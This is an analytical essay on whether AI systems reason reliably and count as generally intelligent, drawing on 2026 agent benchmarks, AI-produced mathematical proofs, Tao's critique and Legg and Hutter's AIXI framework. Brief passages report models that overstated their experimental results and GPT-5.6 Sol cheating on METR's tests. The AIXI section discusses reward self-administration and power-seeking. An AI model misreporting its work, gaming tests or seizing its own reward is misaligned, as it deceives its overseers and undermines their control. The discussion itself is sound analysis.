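OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The type of work mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

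Naam used company data like these to estimate how long a task the agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores and METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project well might be up to ten times as fast, so the same task takes less time inside a company. That leaves a gap of at least three or four times, which fits the view that models are much more reliable on tasks with a clear test of success.

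In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The staff still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

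These failures fit premise 2 only if "reasoning" also covers judgement. An AI could design a test that has no logical errors but measures nothing anyone needs to know. Better accuracy per step wouldn't fix that, and developers can't easily train for judgement because no program can check whether a test is worth running.

### Guessing

A reliable reasoner also has to recognise when it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

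Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

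The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest gives 15 wrong answers. One that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest gives six. The first model knows more, but the second is safer to rely on for a long argument.

A guessed fact is also hard to correct. If a model invents a figure at the start of a calculation, every later step may follow correctly from it, so rechecking those steps will find nothing wrong. The low rates for Google's models suggest that developers can make language models guess less often, though a model that declines to answer too readily would be of little use.

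### The argument that language models cannot reason

Before reasoning models existed, some researchers thought that no amount of improvement would make language models reliable reasoners. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) described these models as "essentially n-gram models on steroids" in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it, using counts of which words have followed them in the past. Kambhampati thought such a system could produce text that looks like a plan but couldn't work one out.

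Planning is a good test because a plan has to be correct at every step. If a robot arm can lift only one block at a time, any plan that has it pick up a block with another on top fails, even if the rest is sensible. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), by Kambhampati's group, checked models' plans with automated planning software, so nobody had to judge whether a plan seemed reasonable. It also tested whether giving the plans to a conventional planning program as a starting point helped it find a correct one.

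Kambhampati concluded that language models could neither plan nor verify plans on their own, but he still thought they could be useful. He proposed an arrangement called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and an outside verifier accepts or rejects them. The verifier must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a plan that breaks the rules.

Later results undermine the claim that models can't plan. A model could hardly complete software tasks that take an expert several hours without planning in some sense. Kambhampati could reply that METR's agents get a good deal of outside verification as they work, because they have tools and can see when their code fails. That doesn't apply to the Olympiad model, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker to correct them.

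Training on checkable answers helps explain what changed. Kambhampati wanted a verifier to check the model's output whenever it was in use. Developers instead used verifiers during training, and the models kept some of the resulting behavior when run without one. His comparison with n-gram models is much more accurate for a network trained only to predict text than for one also rewarded for correct answers.

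Kambhampati's doubts about whether models reason in a principled way have held up better. A system that always worked from the rules of arithmetic would get the same answer however someone phrased the question, and Hassabis reported in 2026 that the best models still did not. Kambhampati was also right that a model's approval of its own work does not guarantee the work is correct. Rechecking lowers the error rate, but only a sound verifier can rule out a whole class of errors. Programs can do this for a proof written in Lean or a plan with exact rules, but nobody has written one that can do it for a legal strategy or a choice of research question.

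## Pairing an idea generator with a checker

Developers may be able to satisfy premise 4 by pairing a fallible model with a sound verifier. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this helps explain why companies are so interested in mathematical AI. He says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that people now recognise "the key to general intelligence" as combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics.

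### The generate-and-check loop

A model proposes an answer, and a checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects it, the harness adds the reason to the text that the model reads, and the model proposes another. This repeats until the checker accepts an answer or the money runs out. The model's weights stay fixed, but its next attempt may be better because the text it is continuing now includes the reason for the rejection.

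AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, runs this loop on open mathematical problems. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes steps of a proof in Lean, and Lean's compiler checks each one. For example, cancelling a factor *x* from both sides of an equation is valid only if *x* isn't zero. If the model cancels *x* without showing this, the compiler stops at that line and reports what is missing. The model can then prove that *x* is never zero, or find that it sometimes is and try another approach. People look at the result only at the end.

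The researchers built four versions. The simplest runs several copies of this loop side by side. The second can also use AlphaProof, an older system for Olympiad problems, to fill gaps in a proof. The third keeps a shared pool of proof sketches, which another language model rates for plausibility and novelty so that the copies can build on the promising ones. The fourth combines all these features.

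The fullest version of Nexus attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem. Nexus failed on the other 344 Erdős problems, but the proof checker Lean rejected the bad proofs, so no mathematician had to read them to find the mistakes.

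When the researchers later gave the nine solved problems to the simplest version, it solved all of them, though at greater cost on the hardest. They attribute this success to better language models and the compiler's feedback. This is good evidence for premise 4 within mathematics, because combining a strong model with a good checker took little special engineering.

Earlier systems needed much more training. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained the original AlphaProof by reinforcement learning on about 80 million mathematical statements in Lean. For hard problems, the system also generated millions of similar ones and trained on them. In 2024 it solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. It was slow, partly because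 it had to prove any known theorem missing from Lean's library before using it.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, scores answers instead of only marking them right or wrong, so it can rank failed attempts by how close they came. A language model writes many programs, each of which produces a candidate answer. The system keeps the best-scoring 10%, works from those, and repeats the cycle tens of thousands of times. In a 2025 study of 67 problems, it rediscovered the best known answer to most and improved on a few. But the method only works for problems that have a quantity to maximize or minimize, just as the search that found Move 37 needed a game with a winner.

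### The arithmetic of trying again

If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore about 99.4%.

Someone still has to find the right answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tries are right. A checker that accepts all 50 but also passes 5% of the 950 wrong answers will let through about 48 of them, so only about half of the answers it accepts are right. If it passes only 0.1% of the wrong answers, about one gets through, and 98% of the accepted answers are right.

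Harder problems need a stricter checker. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are correct, assuming the checker never rejects a correct one.

| Chance that one try is right | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Checker passes 0.1% | Checker passes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% | 91% |

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a developer can still get a 95% chance of at least one right answer by running it about 30,000 times. But a checker that wrongly passes one bad answer in a thousand would then accept about 30 wrong answers along with the three or so right ones. More computing can make up for a weak generator but not for a weak checker, because extra tries increase the accepted wrong answers in the same proportion as the right ones.

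Assuming that tries are independent is optimistic. METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on some tasks and succeeded every time on others. In the extreme case, a model with a 5% success rate might solve one problem in 20 on every try and never solve the other 19, so a hundred tries at a given problem would be no better than one. The similarity of models' ideas makes this worse, because a hundred versions of one bad approach amount to a single try. Feedback and varied starting points help by making later tries differ from earlier ones.

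In Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, the checker is itself a language model. One component proposes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, another looks for errors, and a third revises. The cycle repeats until the checker accepts the solution or the system reaches a limit. In December 2025, the researchers ran it on 700 of Erdős's open problems. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that people could clearly evaluate 200 of its answers, of which 137 were wrong and only 6.5% were useful. If one attempt in 20 had been right, a result like this would mean that the checker was passing about 11% of wrong answers.

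Aletheia did much better on Olympiad-level problems, scoring 95.1% on a set of 30. A checker that is good enough when the generator is usually right can be far too lenient when the generator is usually wrong.

### What AI proved in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the model took its tools from algebraic number theory, which the mathematicians had considered far-fetched for this kind of question. The model met the four conditions that Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, used to explain why nobody had found the answer before: spending serious time on the problem, betting against Erdős, thinking of moving the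 construction into algebraic number theory, and knowing that field's specialised theory well.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that it can, even if the only outside force on the fluid is smooth. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. Terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

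According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff began the work after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth solutions always exist, and others to find a counterexample. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The successful group found its solution 88 hours after the first agents started, and had about 10,000 agents working at once.

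The agents also relied on a strategy devised by people. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the total blows up. Their construction did not solve the prize problem because it needed an outside force that was not smooth. Removing that defect was still a large achievement.

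The agents found their argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to translate it into Lean and get it through the checker. Lean guides the search in Nexus, but OpenAI does not describe it doing so here. The agents could run code, but they apparently kept a very long argument sound mostly by checking it themselves. This is evidence of reliable reasoning, at least when thousands of agents work together.

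Lean shows that the theorem is true, but it does not check the proof in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they use different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

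The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude over about six weeks.

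According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the search toward certain avenues while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he also acknowledged that he had only a limited command of some of the mathematics.

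Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Volunteers from the Lean community certified the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid argument. The volunteers also confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Lean's checker can't do by itself. For practical purposes, a checker like this has a false-pass rate of zero.

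Four days later, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One concerns linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make from limited materials. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, a strict form of efficiency in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data. Running the algorithm on examples couldn't establish this, because there are infinitely many possible cases and a single slow one would refute it.

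The other result disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Methods that move from corner to corner, such as the standard simplex method for linear programming, can therefore need very many steps. The disproof passed Lean's checker. Both questions were decades old, and Francisco Santos had disproved a stricter version of the Hirsch conjecture in 2010.

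On December 2 Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of class groups. A class group measures how far a number system is from having unique prime factorization, as the whole numbers do. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of agents did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems.

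These successes come from a much larger number of attempts. OpenAI ran its agents on all the open Millennium problems before concentrating on the most promising. In October it released more than 700 papers of AI-generated results, and Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retracted some because of mistakes. In his talk *Math 2.0* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing. Still, the results show that a language model, a checker and a large budget can produce mathematics of the highest difficulty.

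### Work without a quick, sound checker

Premise 4 also requires the combination to work across fields, and few fields have anything like Lean. AI research comes closer than most, because researchers can often measure whether a new method works. But each measurement may take hours and cost a lot, so 30,000 tries would be impractical.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a better way to train AI systems. The benchmark was a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports also overstated their results. Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but did not fully solve the task.

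The cost of checking explains part of this. If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, a budget for ten tries gives a 40% chance of at least one success, compared with 99.4% for a hundred. But cost doesn't explain why the newer models fell short, because they already had the idea and only had to make it work. That took skill in running experiments and interpreting the results. The overstated reports are also a sign of poor judgement, since someone who misreads one experiment will choose the next one badly.

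Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, but the failures differ from those of Nexus, where the model can read the compiler's error messages and try again. No program could check whether the agents' working experiments answered the questions well.

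Mathematics also has results that outsiders can't check quickly. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The company did not release the 1,147-page proof. According to the Hindustan Times article, a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct.

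### Terence Tao's "artificial general cleverness"

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks systems like these should have a different name. In December 2025 he wrote that he doubted current tools could reach real AGI, but that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*, he meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by partly improvised means, which might include chance, raw computing power or tricks in the training data. Such a system can still succeed often, especially when strict tests filter out its wrong answers.

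Tao directly challenges the strong claim. He accepts that pairing a prolific idea generator with a strict checker produces something powerful and broad, but he denies that the result is general intelligence.

Tao developed the argument in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Noqta's *Terence Tao Says AI Is Clever, Not Intelligent* (2026) summarises one of its main points: AI has made producing ideas almost effortless, but finding out which ideas are right is no faster, and in science it can take a very long time. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, whose theory put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits but assumed that the orbits were circles. It was closer to the truth than the theory it replaced, yet it made worse predictions.

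The arithmetic above assumed that the checker accepts every right answer. Lean nearly does, since any complete and correct proof written in its language will pass. But a good idea that is still unfinished may fail an experiment or conflict with observations. A generate-and-check loop that scored theories by their predictions would have thrown out Copernicus's idea. To keep working on such an idea, the system would need judgement that the checker can't supply.

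Checking did become quick in mathematics in late 2026. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof took a fifth as long as finding it, and volunteers certified the Riemann proof in a day. In his October talk, Tao treats mathematics as unusual in this respect, because mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, checking one requires no physical experiment, and AI developers have a large, high-quality literature to train on. He says AI performs inadequately on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

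The proofs also cast doubt on the word "cleverness". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had also told Patel that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, which would take more than improvised tricks.

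It is still uncertain whether this proof contains such a new idea. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, studied OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), he says the October proof used many things that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. His first impression was that the Riemann proof was completely different. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points in the plane is a clearer example of a new idea, because it connected two areas in a way that specialists had thought unpromising.

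Tao's distinction depends on how a system reaches its answers, so no list of theorems can refute it. But this also limits what the distinction can show. If "intelligence" rules out chance and brute computation by definition, a machine could prove everything and still be merely clever. As with premise 1, the method matters to the strong claim only if it predicts failure elsewhere. Tao does predict this, and the training-method test and the rejected research papers are evidence for him. The mathematical results have little bearing on his prediction, because they come from the field where his objection is weakest.

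Tao has another objection, which applies even within mathematics. He and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. In his October talk he called problem-solving a proxy for mathematics' longer-term goals, and said the proxy worked well only while proofs were scarce. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the goal is understanding, and that people who lack it can't even work out what they need to know.

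The Riemann proof shows the difference between a correct argument and a good one. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, although Lean had accepted the longer version. The Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof therefore settles whether the hypothesis is true, but anyone hoping it will suggest ideas for other problems must wait until someone has digested it.

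The loop also starts with a question, and people posed all the problems above, though an earlier result complicates this picture. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found a new partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 subordinate agents check its approaches, while the staff offered little beyond encouragement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took this as further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the specific problems people give it. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians then worked out what was new in them and how they related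 to earlier work.

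## General intelligence as success across all environments

The strong claim is about general ability, which includes more than mathematics. The best theoretical argument for it is that a very good predictor combined with a thorough planner would succeed in any field. This argument depends on a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed years before language models were useful.

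In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, reasoning, planning and creativity count only because they help an agent reach its goals. If creative language models that reason reliably are generally intelligent in this sense, they would do well in nearly all environments.

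### Scoring an agent

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. On each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. One head is always the best guess if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player would notice if they were biased and change the guess.

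Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all environments into one score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. A weighting like this is necessary because E is infinite, and this one follows Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief.

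Suppose only three environments existed. In the first, the agent has two buttons, and the same one always gives a reward. The second, adapted from Legg and Hutter, is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives none but lets the agent slide down on the next turn for a much larger one. The third is chess. The table compares a program that can only play chess with a simple learner that notices which actions are rewarded and looks two turns ahead. The program lengths in the table are invented.

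| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | | 0.0002 | 0.12 |

The learner scores about 500 times as much, although it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. Planning also affects an agent's score. In their slide environment, an agent that considered only the next reward would never climb and would collect 1/16 in total, instead of 1/3.

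The measure gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, regardless of how hard it is to do well in them. Chess is hard, but its rules are short. Proving a theorem in Lean is similar, because the checker and the statement make a program of modest length even when the proof is difficult. A clinical trial or a court case would need a far longer program because the environment contains people. The measure therefore gives much more weight to a single task of the kind AI mastered in 2026 than to a single task of the kind that fills most working days.

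### The ideal predictor and the ideal planner

An agent that has to cope with any environment must work out which one it is in. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to do this in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then predicts what comes next by combining the programs' predictions according to their weights.

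Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. Solomonoff induction keeps both possibilities, but gives the formula less weight because it needs a longer program. If that program is 30 bits longer, it gets about a billionth as much weight.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) proves a limit on this method's prediction errors. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability the method gave to the symbol that came next. Over an endless sequence, the squares of these errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method gives the correct symbol less than an even chance at most about 1,400 times, however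 long the sequence runs.

AIXI, which Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, first described in 2000, joins this predictor to a planner that examines every possible course of events. If the agent has two turns left, it chooses the first action a₁ that gives the largest value of

Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) (r₁ + r₂) × ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂)

The symbols e₁ and e₂ stand for the environment's responses, r₁ and r₂ for the rewards they contain, and ξ for the probability that the ideal predictor assigns to those responses given the agent's actions. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do. Taking the max means assuming that the agent will choose the best second action it can after seeing the first response. Each further action in a plan adds another max and Σ.

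AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. The score is an agent's expected reward, with environments weighted as they are in AIXI's initial beliefs, and AIXI maximises its expected reward under those weights. The result is therefore only as persuasive as the weights. Legg and Hutter say that they derived the measure from the mathematics of AIXI.

If one accepts the weights, AIXI is a striking argument for premise 3, because it consists only of a predictor and a planner. The predictor provides memory and continual learning, which Hassabis lists as missing from current models, because it uses the agent's entire history and updates its probabilities after every observation.

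AIXI doesn't need fluent creativity either, because it considers every possible action. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses per turn, a ten-turn plan has 10²⁰ possible courses of events, so any real system needs a way to guess which few deserve attention. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes how brute-force search fails in virtually every field beyond toy problems, including chess. Breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. On this account, a real agent can use a fluent source of ideas in place of AIXI's unlimited computing, which gives supporters of the strong claim a reason to want fluent creativity and reliable reasoning in particular.

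### Legg's step from prediction to agency

Legg applied this theory to language models in 2023, when he told Patel that a powerful general system was "just sort of another step" from a superb sequence predictor. He was thinking of AIXI, with a language model in place of Solomonoff induction. He thought such a predictor had already solved much of the problem.

Later theory makes the remaining step look even smaller. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that applies the same ideal induction directly to the total future reward that each action will bring, without ever building a model of its environment. Almost all the planning is therefore part of the prediction. In the long run, this agent comes within any chosen margin of the best possible behaviour.

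A language model, however, learns to predict text, which seldom records how much reward each available action would have brought. Compressing text is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, and Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that intelligence tests based on text compression had been criticized because it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general AI. Researchers also dispute whether language models approximate the ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues say that training on internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation of it, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title.

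### An ideal that nobody can compute

No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces some data requires knowing whether shorter programs that are still running will ever stop, and no general method can determine that. Hutter designed a computable version that does at least as well as any program up to *l* bits long that takes at most *t* steps per turn, but it needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps per turn. If *l* is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros.

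Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a usable test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, but statisticians still test for randomness by checking for many. Similarly, researchers can estimate an agent's intelligence from a sample of environments and treat AIXI as the ideal that real systems approach.

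This is a good defence of the definition but a weaker one of Legg's inference. The theorem is about a perfect predictor with a perfect planner, and combining a nearly perfect predictor with a nearly perfect planner may not give a nearly perfect system. Suppose 100 plans are all really worth 0.5, and the predictor's estimates are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. A planner that picks the highest estimate will choose a plan that looks worth about 0.6. A planner that compares more plans is more likely to find one that the predictor badly overrates. Adding search to a flawed predictor can therefore amplify its errors unless something outside the predictor checks the result, as Lean does for proofs.

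### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure K on an idealised computer called a universal Turing machine, which can run anything that any computer can. There are infinitely many such machines, each with its own language, and the one used to measure K is called the reference machine.

The choice of reference machine hardly matters for prediction, because switching machines changes every K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which adds a limited number of errors. But it can change intelligence scores enormously. Suppose the reference machine had chess built in, so that specifying it took 1 bit, while the two buttons took 6 bits and the slide took 8. The chess program in the table would then score 0.5 and the learner about 0.015.

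*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how badly AIXI can behave with some reference machines. For any computable rule of behavior, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to an environment in which breaking the rule means no reward ever again. An AIXI built on this machine obeys the rule as long as doing so brings some reward, because breaking it seems too risky. It therefore never learns that it could break the rule without losing all future reward. If the rule is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get about half.

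They could also choose the machine so that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes. An AIXI built on a bad machine can score close to the minimum on an ordinary one. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

The best reply is that nobody would choose such a perverse machine. Legg and Joel Veness tried the idea in practice in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They used random programs sampled from one simple machine as test environments, and found that agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Small changes to the machine made little difference to the results. This is mildly encouraging because it was the first and only machine they tried, though they acknowledged that it was a single data point.

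Nobody has found a general definition of a natural reference machine. One could require a short translator between it and a machine that everyone trusts, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine. In 2023 Legg told Patel that the reference machine was a free parameter and an unresolved part of the problem. He would now choose one that emphasises the environments people live in, and this helped lead him to define AGI by human abilities instead.

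A neutral starting point also has a drawback. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by universal AI, because AIXI begins with no knowledge of roads, or of Earth. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as its rival. As a practical way around the reference machine, they also suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The data would then replace the weights assigned to environments, so a language model's generality would extend mainly to the kinds of situations people have written about.

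### Predicting text and predicting consequences

A system that predicts what an expert will do can go wrong when it starts acting on its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who always knew where the prize was, though the records don't show this. In every record, the opened box contains the prize.

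The model is right to predict a prize in the left box when the expert reaches for it. But when the model picks a box itself, it can only pick at random, so the true chance of a prize is one half. The learned pattern still predicts a prize with certainty, because the model treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is.

A longer version of the problem uses five slot machines, of which machine 1 pays best. The model had learned from an expert who usually chose the best machine, so it treated each of its own choices as a reason to choose the same machine again. In one run of 20 rounds, it chose machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times. When the researchers made the model stop treating its choices as evidence and learn only from the payouts, it found machine 1 in all three runs. More records of the expert would not have fixed this error, because they would still leave out what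 the expert knew.

AIXI avoids this mistake because its predictor computes how the environment would respond to each action. Solomonoff's original method solves what Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls passive prediction problems. Legg and Hutter made a similar point in 2007, writing that success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator". Legg's step from predicting to acting therefore also changes what the system has to predict.

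Developers have partly made that change. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when observations reveal enough of what the expert knew, and an agent gets that kind of information when it sees its own code fail. Reinforcement learning also helps where feedback is quick and clear, because the reward depends on the results of the model's own attempts. But when a model advises on a company's strategy, the results may take years to appear, and there may never be evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

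### Where reward and exploration come from

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reward comes from the environment. They admit that the real universe doesn't provide rewards, and that a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system to judge how well things were going. It would have to be separate because an agent in control of its own reward could always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. A reward-maximising AIXI would also arguably seek power at its creators' expense. Partly for that reason, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than collecting reward, though someone still has to specify the goal.

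If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, this only slightly weakens the strong claim, because choosing the goals is a separate matter. It is a bigger problem for the idea that a predictor with a planner is a finished system. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, it was pursuing the score effectively, and better planning would have helped it cheat.

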